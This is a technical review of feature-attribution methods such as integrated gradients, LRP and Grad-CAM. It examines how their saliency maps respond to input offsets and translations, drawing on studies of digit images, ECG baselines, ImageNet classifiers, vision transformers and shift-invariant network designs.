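Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, constructed two networks to show the effect of changed values. The second network's inputs are those of the first, f₁, plus a fixed vector m. A first-layer neuron of f₁ computes w·x + b, where w holds its weights and b is its bias. The second network, f₂, has the same weights but the bias b − w·m, so its neuron computes

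w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

All later layers therefore receive the same values as before, so f₂(x + m) = f₁(x) for every x, and the gradients are equal too.

Kindermans and colleagues call a saliency method input invariant if it responds to a transformation of the input only as much as the network does. Here the output doesn't change, so the saliency map shouldn't either. They tested this on handwritten digits, using networks with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons and 98.3% accuracy. The first network took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the second from −1 to 0, so m was −1 at every pixel.

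| Method | Reference | Same map for both networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Guided Backprop, PatternNet | None | Yes |
| Gradient times input | None | No |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | No |
| Integrated gradients | Black image | Yes |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | Zero | No |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | PatternAttribution | Yes |

Guided Backprop and PatternNet are meant to find input patterns that activate the network's neurons. Deep Taylor decomposition distributes the output backwards through the layers, measuring each neuron's inputs against a reference. With a zero reference, it is the same as LRP. PatternAttribution instead estimates the reference from the training data. Averaging over noisy copies of the input with SmoothGrad did not change whether a method passed or failed.

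The earlier product function, x₁x₂ at (2, 3), shows how the failures arise. Subtracting 1 from both values gives the input (1, 2), and the compensated model (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) still outputs 6:

| Method | Original model | Compensated model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Gradient times input | (6, 6) | (3, 4) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (3, 3) | (2, 3) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline moved to (−1, −1) | – | (3, 3) |

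Gradient times input fails because it multiplies the same gradients by different input values. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also fail, because the shift changes what zero represents. In the digit experiment, zero is black for the first network and white for the second, so one map compares the digit with a black image and the other with a white one. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that a pixel equal to the baseline always scores zero, which is a problem if a black baseline is used to explain a picture of a blackbird. For the second digit network, the pure white strokes score zero and the black background receives all the attribution.

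### Baselines that move with the data

In *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, Tan (2022) objects that the comparison between the zero and black baselines is unfair. Kindermans and colleagues define black as the lowest pixel value in the data, so the black baseline moves from 0 to −1 along with the images, while the zero baseline stays at 0. Tan recovered the original map by adding the same offset to the zero baseline as to the images.

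The algebra supports this objection. Since f₂(u) = f₁(u − m), the second network has the same gradients along the path from x′ + m to x + m as the first has along the path from x′ to x, and the two paths are the same length. Lundstrom and colleagues discuss a more general property, affine scale invariance, which also allows each input to be rescaled, and note that it still holds when integrated gradients are averaged over a distribution of baselines. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves this invariance for a family of methods that includes both integrated gradients and Shapley–Shubik.

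All of this holds even if m is not uniform. Yet Tan reports that after adding a cross-shaped pattern to the images, moving the zero baseline by the same pattern did not restore the map. He concludes that the altered network is effectively a new model. That can't be the reason if the biases cancel the pattern. His evidence is that the cross distorts the curve of the network's uncertainty over images of one uniform value. But the matching path in the altered network runs through images with the cross added, which the curve doesn't include.

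The set-up may have prevented the biases from cancelling the offset. For example, a convolutional filter has the same bias at every position, so the bias cannot cancel an offset that varies across the image. If the layer pads its input with zeros, even a uniform offset leaves an error at the edges. The networks of Kindermans and colleagues avoided both problems because every first-layer neuron had its own bias.

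### Checkerboards and cats

The black baseline also fails if the offset m is not uniform. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard to every digit, the checkerboard appeared in the integrated gradients maps for every baseline they tried. A baseline set to the lowest pixel value is still a uniform image, but the correct baseline would have been the original black image plus the checkerboard.

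They then chose m to produce a map of their own design. If ŝ is the desired map and ∇f₁(x) the gradient, they set

m = ŝ / ∇f₁(x) − x

with the division done pixel by pixel. Gradient times input at x + m is then exactly ŝ. They used a hand-drawn cat for ŝ and limited m to between −0.3 and 0.3 to keep the digit visible. A cat duly appeared in the explanation of a digit, with gradient times input, LRP and both versions of integrated gradients.

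Only PatternAttribution was unaffected. It multiplies a neuron's weights by a vector a, which it estimates from the covariance between the neuron's inputs and its output. Adding a constant doesn't change a covariance, so for linear neurons a stays exactly the same. For ReLU neurons, the printed formula mixes averages over the inputs that activate the neuron with the average output over all inputs, so the offset doesn't cancel completely. It would cancel if every average were over activating inputs. The software may have used only those inputs, or the difference may have been too small to see.

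Input invariance therefore depends more on the baseline than on integrated gradients itself. In practice, someone who changes the pixel scaling but leaves the baseline at zero will get a different map from an equivalent model. Quantus, a toolkit for evaluating explanations, includes input invariance as a metric with a default offset of −1. A poor result for integrated gradients may only mean that the baseline stayed at zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats the baseline as a setting with its own assumptions. One way to make them explicit is to choose an actual picture, such as a black image, and preprocess it exactly like the input.

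### Offsets in wavelet and Fourier coefficients

A uniform offset affects only some of the wavelet coefficients. Each detail is a sum of neighbouring samples weighted by the high-pass filter h, whose values add up to zero. Adding c to every sample therefore gives

Σₖ hₖ(xₖ + c) = Σₖ hₖxₖ + c Σₖ hₖ = Σₖ hₖxₖ

so the detail stays the same. The values of the low-pass filter add up to √2, so the averages rise by √2·c in the first round, 2c in the second and 2^(J/2)·c after J rounds. This assumes circular filtering. With zero padding, the offset creates a jump at the edge of the signal, and the details there change too.

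Coefficient gradients don't depend on the offset if the network compensates for it, so the noise-averaged version of WAM would pass this test. The path-integrated version, with all coefficients starting from zero, would not. Take the step signal shifted by one sample, with one round of Haar and half the sum of squares as the model. Subtract ½ from every sample and compensate in the model:

| | No offset | Offset of −½ |
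|---|---|---|
| Model output | 2 | 2 |
| Scores of the averages | ¼, 0, ¼, 1 | 0, −¼, 0, ¾ |
| Scores of the details | ¼, 0, ¼, 0 | ¼, 0, ¼, 0 |
| Total score | 2 | 1 |
| Fine-scale share | 25% | 50% |

The details and their scores are unchanged, but the fine-scale share doubles because the total falls. The total falls because the compensated model outputs 1 instead of 0 at the zero baseline.

The detail scores stay fixed only because this model treats each coefficient separately. Suppose instead that the output is the product of an average a and a detail d. With a zero baseline, each receives a score of ad/2. If an offset adds μ to the average and the model subtracts it again, the detail's score becomes (a − μ)d/2. A neural network's response to an edge often depends on the brightness around it, so an offset can change the scores at every scale.

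In a Fourier transform, a uniform offset changes only the k = 0 coefficient, which represents the mean. The high relevance of the mean in Vielhaben and colleagues' heartbeat classifier may therefore depend partly on the choice of zero voltage in the recordings.

### A resting heartbeat as the baseline

Circular shifts leave a uniform baseline unchanged, so integrated gradients from zero can fail the offset test but still shift correctly with the input. A non-uniform baseline has to shift too. For example, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a method whose path depends on the difference between input and baseline. It shows that the map shifts with the input if the classifier is invariant and the whole difference shifts, which requires shifting the baseline as well.

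Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, use such a baseline. They argue that a flat line at zero corresponds to no state of a living heart, and that cardiologists judge an electrocardiogram by comparing it with one taken at rest. They therefore use a recording of the person sitting. Since the two recordings can start at different points in the heartbeat, they first shift the resting one circularly to match. If t is the target and b the resting recording, they choose the shift

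s = argmaxₚ |Σₖ tₖ bₖ₊ₚ|

where p runs from 0 to P − 1 and P is the length of one resting heartbeat. The sum multiplies the two recordings sample by sample, so it is large when their peaks coincide. Integrated gradients then run from the shifted baseline to the target.

The paper defines the wrap-around in two ways. In the formula, the index returns to the start after P samples, which repeats the first heartbeat. In the matrix version, which Getnet and colleagues call equivalent, it returns only at the end of the recording. The two agree only if the recording consists of a whole number of identical resting heartbeats. The text also describes s as a shift to the right, but the index k + s moves the baseline to the left.

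If the search covered every circular position and had a single best match, shifting the target would shift the best baseline by the same amount, and an invariant network's attribution scores would shift with it. Searching only one heartbeat saves computation, but a shifted target may then match a different resting heartbeat, which has a slightly different shape.

### The P and T waves

Getnet and colleagues tested the method on 54 people who did seven activities for two minutes each: sitting, standing, walking, climbing stairs, descending stairs, skipping and running. A wearable device recorded three electrocardiogram leads, which measure the heart from different angles, at 512 samples per second. A residual network, which has shortcut connections that skip some layers, recognised the activity from these recordings with 98.5% accuracy. Sitting is also the baseline, so the scores describe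 how an activity differs from sitting.

Each heartbeat begins with a small P wave, followed by the tall, narrow QRS complex, whose peak is called R, and then the broader T wave. Getnet and colleagues divided the interval between successive R peaks into four equal parts, which they match roughly to the ST segment, the T wave, the P wave and the PQ segment. They added up the scores in each part. The second and third parts almost always scored higher than the first and fourth, which contain the QRS complex. The researchers conclude that the network relied mainly on the T and P waves, whose shapes change with exertion.

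The evidence is better for the T wave than for the P wave. At 60 beats per minute, each part lasts 250 milliseconds. The P wave usually begins 120 to 200 milliseconds before the QRS complex, so it would fall in the fourth part, not the third. At 120 beats per minute, each part lasts 125 milliseconds and much of the P wave moves into the third, so the match is more plausible for running than for standing.

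The alignment may also lower the QRS scores. R peaks are tall, so they dominate the sum, and the best match tends to place a resting R peak on top of a target one. The difference between target and baseline is then small near the peak, which lowers the scores there. Getnet and colleagues instead attribute the low scores to small gradients, because exercise changes the QRS complex least. Repeating the analysis with a flat baseline would help separate the two explanations.

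### Near-equal and inverted matches

A small change in the target can abruptly change the best match. For example, if the baseline is a single peak, (1, 0, 0, 0), and the target is (1, 0, 0.99, 0), the peak aligns with the first sample. With half the sum of squares as the model, the scores are (0, 0, 0.49, 0). If noise changes the target to (0.99, 0, 1, 0), the baseline's peak moves to the third sample and the scores become (0.49, 0, 0, 0).

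Exercise makes such near-ties likely. If a runner's heart beats twice as fast as at rest, the resting peaks can line up with either the odd or the even beats, and both positions match about equally well. The beats without a matching resting peak then differ most from the baseline. Averaging the scores over all good matches would be more stable than choosing one.

The absolute value in the formula causes a different problem, because the method can choose a shift that gives a strongly negative sum. With the same single-peak baseline and the target (2, −3, 0, 0), it aligns the baseline's upward peak with the target's downward peak, −3. Adding 1 to every sample of the target gives (3, −2, 1, 1), and the method aligns the baseline's peak with the first sample instead. The choice of shift therefore depends on a constant offset, as in the experiment by Kindermans and colleagues.

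Getnet and colleagues scale the recordings to between 0 and 1 before passing them to the network. If they also align the scaled recordings, no sum can be negative, so taking the absolute value has no effect. On unscaled recordings, it would be safer to subtract each recording's mean and drop the absolute value.

Getnet and colleagues do not measure whether the scores are stable under shifts, despite the paper's title. They show one resting recording before and after alignment, but they do not compare scores before and after shifting a target by a known amount, or compare aligned baselines with unaligned or flat ones.

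An existing benchmark could test whether alignment improves the explanations. Suh, Kim and colleagues (2022) compared eleven methods in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram*, using recordings in which every heartbeat has a label. The highest score from integrated gradients fell on an abnormal beat in 68% of cases, compared with 70% for Grad-CAM and 19% for random scores. They standardised each recording to a mean of zero, which removes any uniform offset before the network receives it. They did not test shifted recordings either, but the labels could be used to check whether the highest score stays on the same beat.

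## Tests of attribution maps on translated inputs

Two experiments from 2023 shifted inputs and measured how closely the attribution maps shifted with them. One used networks built to be invariant, and the other used ordinary image classifiers. Later work has added some results for transformers, but the 2023 experiments still appear to be the most detailed published tests on translated inputs.

### The equivariance score

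Crabbé and van der Schaar compare the map of each shifted input with the shifted map of the original. For an attribution method A and an input x, they average the similarity over a set G of shifts:

Equiv(A, x) = (1/|G|) Σ s[A(Tx), T A(x)]

The sum runs over every shift T in G, and |G| is the number of shifts. The similarity s is the cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), which is 1 for two maps that differ only in overall strength and 0 for two maps that don't overlap. A score of 1 therefore means the map moves correctly with every shift.

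Some explanations should stay the same when the input is shifted. Example-based methods list the training examples that mattered most for a prediction, and concept-based methods check whether a layer of the network represents a concept such as "shoe". For these methods, an invariance score uses A(x) in place of T A(x). If the explanation consists of yes-or-no answers, s is the fraction that agree.

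### Translated heartbeats and clothing

The study covers twelve explanation methods and seven datasets, but most of the datasets involve other symmetries, such as reordering the atoms of a molecule or rotating a photograph. Two involve translation:

| | Heartbeats | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 187 samples of an electrocardiogram | 28 × 28 pixel image with a border of 10 black pixels |
| Classes | 2 (normal, abnormal) | 10 |
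| Shifts | All 187 circular shifts | 100 (0 to 9 pixels in each direction) |
| Test inputs | 1,000 | 500 |

Both networks have three convolutional layers that keep the output at every position and wrap around at the edges. A final average over all positions makes the output exactly invariant to shifts, so any equivariance score below 1 comes from the explanation method.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested integrated gradients and five other attribution methods. Feature ablation replaces one input value at a time with a baseline value, occlusion replaces a whole window of values, and feature permutation takes the replacement from another input. DeepLift compares each neuron's activity on the input with its activity on the baseline. Gradient Shap averages gradients at random points between the input and randomly drawn baselines.

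Gradient Shap and feature permutation consistently failed to follow the symmetries. The study reports most scores only in plots, but it gives numerical similarities for five clothing images on which Gradient Shap failed badly: 0.06, 0.08, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.21. Each shift left the network's output practically unchanged. The researchers chose these images to illustrate failure, so their scores are not typical.

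They blame the random baselines, which need not stay the same when the input is shifted. However, they say in their appendix that they used zeros for every method that needed a baseline. If that includes Gradient Shap, the randomness must come from another step, such as the choice of points along the path.

A random method can produce two different maps for the same unshifted image, and that difference lowers its score for following the shift. For example, if the model is half the sum of squares of its inputs, integrated gradients from a baseline b gives sample i the attribution (xᵢ² − bᵢ²)/2. If the entries of b are independent draws from one distribution, the average map over many draws shifts perfectly with the input, but a map from a single draw doesn't. Running Gradient Shap twice on each unshifted image would show how much of its low score is due to noise.

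### The theorem on invariant baselines

The theorem by Crabbé and van der Schaar that a baseline with Tx′ = x′ makes gradient methods equivariant covers all attributions of the form

A(x) = (x − x′) ⊙ ∫₀¹ φ(t) ∇f(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

where ⊙ multiplies element by element and φ weights the points on the path. Setting φ = 1 gives integrated gradients. Putting all the weight at t = 1, with a zero baseline, gives gradient times input.

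As with reordered wavelet coefficients, A(Tx) = T A(x) because the shift reorders x − x′ and the gradient in the same way at every point of the path.

A similar argument applies to methods that replace one input value at a time, but not to an occlusion window that moves in steps of several pixels, because the window's positions form a grid.

The first of the study's five guidelines is to use a baseline that the shift doesn't change. The second is to use example-based methods that work from the training loss, which are automatically invariant. Methods that compare a network's internal representations need an invariant layer, such as one after the final average, and the third guideline applies the same advice to concepts. The fourth is to average an explanation over shifts if it should be invariant but isn't.

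### Nearly invariant networks

Crabbé and van der Schaar's fifth guideline is not to assume that a method that works on an invariant network also works on a nearly invariant one. To test this, they removed the final average from their heartbeat and clothing networks, so that each position had its own weights in the next layer. They trained one version on randomly shifted data. Its output became almost invariant, but its attribution maps followed the shifts much less well.

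A function's gradient can change a lot even when its value barely changes. For example, adding 0.01·sin(1000x₁) to a model changes its output by at most 0.01 but its gradient by up to 10. So even if f(Tx) is close to f(x), the network may still have contributed to a change in the attribution map.

The main text mentions only one change to the original heartbeat network, the missing average, but the appendix also lists three pooling layers in the modified version, each of which keeps one value out of two. The sizes confirm this, since the 187 positions shrink to 93, 46 and 23, and 23 positions with 128 channels each give the 2,944 inputs listed for the next layer. Some of the damage to the maps may therefore come from the grid of the pooling layers.

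The clothing network is harder to interpret because its appendix table lists the same pooling layers, but the next layer has 294,912 inputs (48 × 48 × 128), which would mean that no pooling took place.

On the heartbeat network trained with shifted data, the researchers also compared the equivariance score with sensitivity, a standard measure of the largest change in the map when each sample changes by at most 0.02. Maps with higher sensitivity tended to have lower equivariance, but the correlation ranged only from −0.62 for integrated gradients to −0.23 for feature ablation. Even the strongest correlation leaves about 60% of the variation unexplained, so testing a method with small perturbations cannot replace testing it with shifted inputs.

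### Translated photographs

The second experiment used photographs from ImageNet. In *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, Tětková and Hansen assume that changing an image's brightness, hue or saturation should not change its attribution map, but that translating, rotating or scaling the image should transform the map in the same way. They trained three convolutional networks (ResNet50, VGG16 and EfficientNetV2 small) and applied eight attribution methods. The published table covers a ResNet50 trained with heavy data augmentation, on the 391 of 500 random images that it classified correctly.

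Gaps left by a translation were filled with black, and the maps were compared only where the original and translated images overlapped. One measure was the Pearson correlation between the two maps, after applying the same translation to the original map. The other was the number of pixels shared by the two maps' sets of 1,000 most important pixels. In a 224 × 224 image, two random sets of 1,000 pixels would share about 20.

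To summarise the results, they plotted the correlation against the size of the change and calculated the area under the curve as a fraction of the maximum. They divided this fraction by the same fraction for the probability of the correct class, after moving that curve up to start at 1. A result below 1 means the map was less stable than the prediction. They chose the range of changes so that the average class probability fell by at least 10% at one end or the other.

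| Method | Translation | Rotation | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backprop | 0.875 | 0.819 | 1.005 |
| LRP, EpsilonPlusFlat | 0.792 | 0.796 | 0.923 |
| LRP, EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | 0.706 | 0.691 | 0.662 |
| LRP, EpsilonGammaBox | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.632 |
| Deconvolution | 0.449 | 0.434 | 0.975 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.327 | 0.209 | 0.478 |
| Gradient | 0.246 | 0.127 | 0.468 |
| Gradient times input | 0.245 | 0.126 | 0.330 |

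The three LRP versions use different rules for dividing relevance among neurons. Guided Backprop and Deconvolution resemble the gradient but treat ReLUs differently during the backward pass.

The second LRP version was the only method that translation hurt less than brightness did. Translation hurt the three gradient-based methods at the bottom of the table less than rotation did, perhaps because rotating an image requires interpolating between pixels. VGG16 and EfficientNetV2 showed similar patterns, and training with more augmentation made little difference.

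Tětková and Hansen conclude that current explanation methods can't reliably justify a network's output. That is a fair warning for a user who compares heatmaps of two slightly different photographs. But the plain gradient's score of 0.246 doesn't show that the gradient misdescribes the network. If the network were exactly invariant and the shifts were circular, the gradient would shift exactly with the input. The shortfall must therefore come from the ResNet50, which isn't exactly invariant, or from the image boundary. Dividing by the class probability doesn't remove the network's contribution to the shortfall, because the gradient can change while the probability stays the same.

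Guided Backprop, the most stable method in the table, is also one of the least faithful. When the researchers blacked out the pixels it ranked highest, the class probability fell less than it did for other methods. Deconvolution had the same problem. The researchers cite Nie and colleagues, who found that both methods partly reconstruct the image and depend little on the network. A map that only copied the image would shift perfectly with it but would not explain the network's output. The LRP versions did well on both stability and faithfulness.

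### How a similarity score can mislead

The simplest mistake is to compare the two maps without undoing the shift. If a map consists of a single bright pixel that moves by one pixel with the input, the old and new maps have a cosine similarity of 0 before realignment and 1 after it. A map of broad, smooth patches would lose much less similarity without realignment, so skipping this step also distorts the ranking of the methods by penalising the sharpest maps most.

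Cosine similarity can also overstate how similar two maps are. Many methods report absolute values, and two maps without negative scores can't have a negative cosine similarity. If every pixel of two unrelated maps has a random value between 0 and 1, their cosine similarity is about 0.75. Their Pearson correlation is about 0, because Pearson correlation subtracts each map's mean. A method that returned the same constant map for every input would have a perfect equivariance score under circular shifts. Comparing maps of different images would show what similarity to expect from unrelated explanations.

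Class-activation methods such as Grad-CAM often compute a 7 × 7 map and enlarge it to the image's 224 × 224 pixels, so each cell is 32 pixels wide and the map can't follow an 8-pixel shift exactly. Suppose one cell is bright and the image moves 8 pixels to the right. The correct map is now a bright block that covers three quarters of the old cell and one quarter of the next. The closest 7 × 7 map gives these cells brightness in the ratio 3 to 1, and its cosine similarity with the correct map is only 0.79. Smooth enlargement changes this number but doesn't restore the missing resolution. A score of 0.79 could therefore mean that the method is working as well as its resolution allows.

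The new pixels that a shift brings in at the edge are harder to correct for. Comparing only the overlapping area leaves out their scores, but they still affect the network's output and can change the gradient elsewhere. Filling the gap with black creates an artificial edge, and wrapping a photograph around creates a seam. The clothing images avoid these problems because their black borders are wider than the largest shift.

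### The invariant-network control

Running the same test on a network that is invariant by construction shows how much of the change comes from the attribution method and how much from the network. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue more generally for separating the two. They object that the usual notion of robustness largely ignores differences in the model's outputs, and call for a metric that reveals weaknesses in the attribution method rather than in the network.

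The heartbeat and clothing networks of Crabbé and van der Schaar are suitable controls because they use circular filtering, keep every output and average over all positions at the end. The test would have four steps:

1. Shift the input circularly and confirm that the output changes only by rounding error.
2. Shift the new pixel gradient back and confirm that it matches the original one.
3. Run the attribution method twice on the unshifted input, with different random seeds, to measure its noise.
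4. Compare its map of the original input with its realigned map of the shifted input.

Any difference in the fourth step that exceeds the noise comes from the explanation method, including its baseline and any transform. If the method passes this control but fails on an ordinary classifier, the cause is the classifier or the boundary. The ordinary classifier must still be tested, because it is the network people want explained.

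A pretrained network can sometimes serve as a partial control. A standard ResNet50 reduces each 224-pixel side of an image to 7 positions, then averages over them. If circular padding replaces its zero padding, a circular shift by 32 pixels moves the final features by exactly one position and leaves the output unchanged. This control would work for pixel maps, but not for a wavelet transform of up to five levels, because the spacing of the wavelet grid divides evenly into 32 pixels. The shift would therefore cause no grid error, and the test would not detect the errors that other shifts cause.

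### Transformer results from 2025 and 2026

Both 2023 experiments on translation used convolutional networks. Vision transformers instead cut an image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and process them as a sequence. No published study appears to have repeated either experiment in full on vision transformers, but several later papers include part of such a test.

*HiLRP* (2026), which introduces a version of LRP for vision transformers, provides the most direct measurements. It proves that its map moves with the image under a condition that an idealised circular model satisfies exactly, and a numerical check on such a model agrees. It also tests the method on Swin-T, a pretrained transformer that computes attention within fixed windows. When the image moved by a whole number of windows, the maps had a rank correlation of about 0.90, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map.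 The network's computation drifted by about 0.07, and the maps became less consistent as the drift grew.

*HiLRP* interprets this as evidence that the attribution tracks the model and not the image. The result fits that interpretation but doesn't prove it, because a map that loses accuracy for its own reasons could also get worse as the network drifts. A plain gradient would be exact on an invariant model, so the low gradient scores probably reflect how sensitive slopes are to small changes in the network. Shifts by whole windows are also the easiest case for Swin-T, so the result doesn't show what happens when the image moves by one pixel and the contents of every patch change.

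The evidence in *DAVE* is mostly visual. The paper shows maps before and after a rotation of 5° combined with shifts of 20 pixels horizontally and 8 vertically. DAVE's map highlights the same features, while those of two other transformer methods, AttnLRP and LeGrad, change. But DAVE averages over rotations of up to 20° and shifts of up to a tenth of the image (about 22 pixels), a range that includes this example. The paper's numerical tests measure whether the map falls on the right object and what happens when pixels are deleted, not equivariance.

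Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, report a stability score only for mirror images. It measures the overlap between the highlighted regions before and after a horizontal flip, with a penalty for very large regions. Two standard transformers scored only 0.14 and 0.15. For translation, which they test by cropping the image, they measure classification accuracy and give only example maps. In one example, the highlighted region moves from a motorcycle to the road. Cropping also changes the image's content, so the example can't show whether the network or the explanation caused the move.

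The invariant-network control may now be possible with a transformer. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) describes one designed for shift invariance, whose predictions are about 99% consistent under circular shifts, including shifts by fractions of a pixel. A researcher would still need to check that its gradient shifts with the input, because consistent predictions don't guarantee this.

### Extending the tests to wavelet and Fourier scores

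None of these experiments scored wavelet or Fourier coefficients. The clothing experiment could easily be extended to them. Its padded images are 48 pixels wide and high, which allows four rounds of a decimated wavelet transform without further padding. The heartbeat recordings have an odd length, 187, so they would need padding before the first round.

For integrated gradients with a zero baseline, the theory predicts that the scores of Fourier coefficients stay the same for all 100 displacements of the clothing images. Decimated wavelet scores are guaranteed to keep their values for 25 displacements at the finest level, 9 at the second, 4 at the third and only the unshifted position at the fourth. Undecimated wavelet scores should move with the image for all 100.

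Cosine similarity would be a poor way to compare scale shares in this experiment. For the step signal, the one-sample shift changes the shares from 100% and 0% to 75% and 25%, yet the cosine similarity between the two sets of shares is still 0.95. It would be better to report the change in percentage points.

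## Classifiers whose learned features depend on position

The predictions for the clothing images hold only if the network is invariant to shifts. Most image classifiers are not, because their filters, nonlinear units and final layers can all make the output or its gradient depend on an object's position. A wavelet or Fourier transform can't remove this dependence, since it only re-expresses the network's gradient.

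### The scattering transform

Mallat's scattering transform is a useful point of comparison, because it resembles a convolutional network but has provable stability. Fichera, Ivkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Scattering*, use it as a simple baseline for estimating uncertainty on images. It convolves the image f with a complex wavelet ψ, takes the magnitude of each output, and averages over all positions:

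S = average of |f ∗ ψ|

The first two steps are equivariant, and averaging makes the result invariant. To retain more detail, the transform applies a second wavelet and a second modulus before averaging. With four scales and eight orientations, it produces 32 features from one wavelet and 384 from two.

The modulus is essential because a wavelet's response to a wave of matching frequency oscillates around zero, so averaging it directly would give zero. The magnitude of the response is steady, and a shift changes only the phase, which the modulus discards. *The Stability Landscape in Wave-Packet Scattering* (2026) describes this step as demodulation, which a radio receiver uses to recover a slow signal from a fast carrier wave.

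If the transform keeps every filter output and averages over the whole circular image, any classifier built on it is exactly invariant to shifts, so its pixel gradient shifts with the input. A windowed version averages over a neighbourhood to preserve some information about location, and is stable only for shifts much smaller than the window. For a pure shift, Mallat's stability bound is proportional to the length of the shift divided by the width of the window.

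Mallat also proved that the distance between the features of two images never exceeds the distance between the images. This limits how far the features can move, but not how abruptly their slopes can change. A similar result covers small deformations, but it depends on the shape of the wavelets. *The Stability Landscape in Wave-Packet Scattering* proves that for systems such as shearlets, whose frequency channels are thinner than those of wavelets, arbitrarily small smooth deformations can move energy from one channel to the next. An undecimated shearlet transform therefore solves the problem of shifts, but not necessarily of slight stretching.

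A trained classifier goes through similar steps with fewer guarantees:

| Step | Scattering transform | Typical convolutional classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Fixed wavelets | Learned filters, often with a stride |
| Nonlinearity | Complex modulus | ReLU and max pooling |
| Removal of position | Smooth average | Repeated strides, then an average or dense layers |

The windowed scattering transform also discards outputs, but it first applies a smooth average that suppresses the frequencies that would cause aliasing. A trained network often discards outputs without first suppressing these frequencies.

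### Strides and pooling

A layer with a stride of two subsamples by computing only every second filter output, as the decimated wavelet transform does. According to Mouton and colleagues, Azulay and Weiss showed that shifting an image by one pixel, which a person would not notice, could severely change the confidence of three standard classifiers, VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2. Azulay and Weiss blamed subsampling that ignores the sampling theorem.

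However, strides do not always make the output less stable. Suppose a layer receives 2, 2, 3, 3, 1, 1, 2, 2 with zeros on both sides and keeps every second value. Because neighbouring values are mostly equal, it keeps 2, 3, 1, 2 whether or not the signal has moved by one place. Mouton and colleagues call this similarity between neighbours local homogeneity, and they increase it with larger pooling windows. They trained networks on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, and measured the cosine similarity between the outputs for original images and for copies shifted by up to 10 pixels. Raising the total stride from 1 to 8 increased the similarity from 0.62 to 0.79 with max pooling over 5 × 5 windows, but reduced it slightly, from 0.63 to 0.61, with 2 × 2 windows.

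A stride helps here because it makes the shift smaller in the later layers. With a total stride of eight, a shift of eight pixels at the input becomes a shift of one position, so the dense layers at the end of these networks, which have separate weights for each position, have less movement to compensate for. However, a more stable output does not imply a more stable gradient. In the example, the layer uses the first 2 of its pair before the shift and the second 2 afterwards, so the gradient falls on a different part of the pattern.

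### Repairs to downsampling

Zhang's remedy, blurred pooling, takes the maximum at every position, blurs the result and only then discards values. The earlier filter output, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, illustrates the effect of the blur. Keeping every second value gave 0, 1, 1, 0 before a one-sample shift and 0, 0, 2, 2 after it, so the sum doubled from 2 to 4. Blurring first with the weights (¼, ½, ¼) gives 0, 1, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, 0.25, 1.5, 1.25. The individual values still differ, but both sets sum to 3. A final average would therefore be the same before and after the shift, although a nonlinear unit placed before the average could make the two averages differ.

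Chaman and Dokmanić's adaptive polyphase sampling (APS) instead moves the grid, keeping the one whose values have the most energy. In the same example, the two grids contain 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0, 2, 2, 0, and APS keeps the grid with the 2s wherever the signal lies. The result is exact for circular shifts by whole pixels.

*Alias-Free ViT* compares APS with a third approach, which filters out aliasing throughout the network. The comparison uses XCiT, a vision transformer that begins with several strided convolutions. Consistency is the percentage of ImageNet test images whose predicted class survives a random circular shift, and the worst-case column counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly at every whole-pixel shift of up to 6 pixels in each direction:

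| XCiT-Small | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Worst-case accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% | 69 hours |
| APS | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 81.3% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% | 487 hours |

The standard network's prediction changes for about one image in twelve. APS prevents all of these changes for whole-pixel shifts but not for half-pixel shifts, because no grid of whole pixels matches a pattern that has moved by half a pixel. The alias-free version handles both kinds of shift almost equally well but takes seven times as long to train as the standard network.

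These figures count class labels, which can stay the same while the scores behind them change. APS is exactly invariant, so its gradient must shift with the input, which is an advantage for attributions. But when two grids have nearly equal energy, a tiny change in the input makes the network switch grids, and the output can jump. Integrated gradients average the slope along a path and miss these jumps, so the attributions lose completeness if the path crosses such a switch.

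Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026), in *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, propose a related fix. Their layer finds the largest value in a feature map, centres a set of smooth functions on it, and describes the map by how strongly it matches each function. Keeping only the smoother functions reduces the size of the map. When the image shifts, the largest value and the functions shift together, so the description doesn't change. They report that 100% of classifications stayed the same when images were shifted, on three datasets of small images.

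The proof covers circular shifts by whole pixels and assumes that the layer always finds the same maximum. If several pixels share the highest value, as often happens in the white strokes of a handwritten digit, the choice depends on a tie-breaking rule, which may select a different part of the image after a shift. Near-ties cause the same weakness here as in the alignment of heartbeats.

A simpler proposal changes only the end of the network. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) added averages over all positions to VGG-16, whose usual dense layers give each position its own weights. On 160 ImageNet classes, the average relative loss of performance under shifts of up to 50 pixels fell from 0.09 to 0.05. The smallest version had 82,080 trainable parameters, down from 5.2 million.

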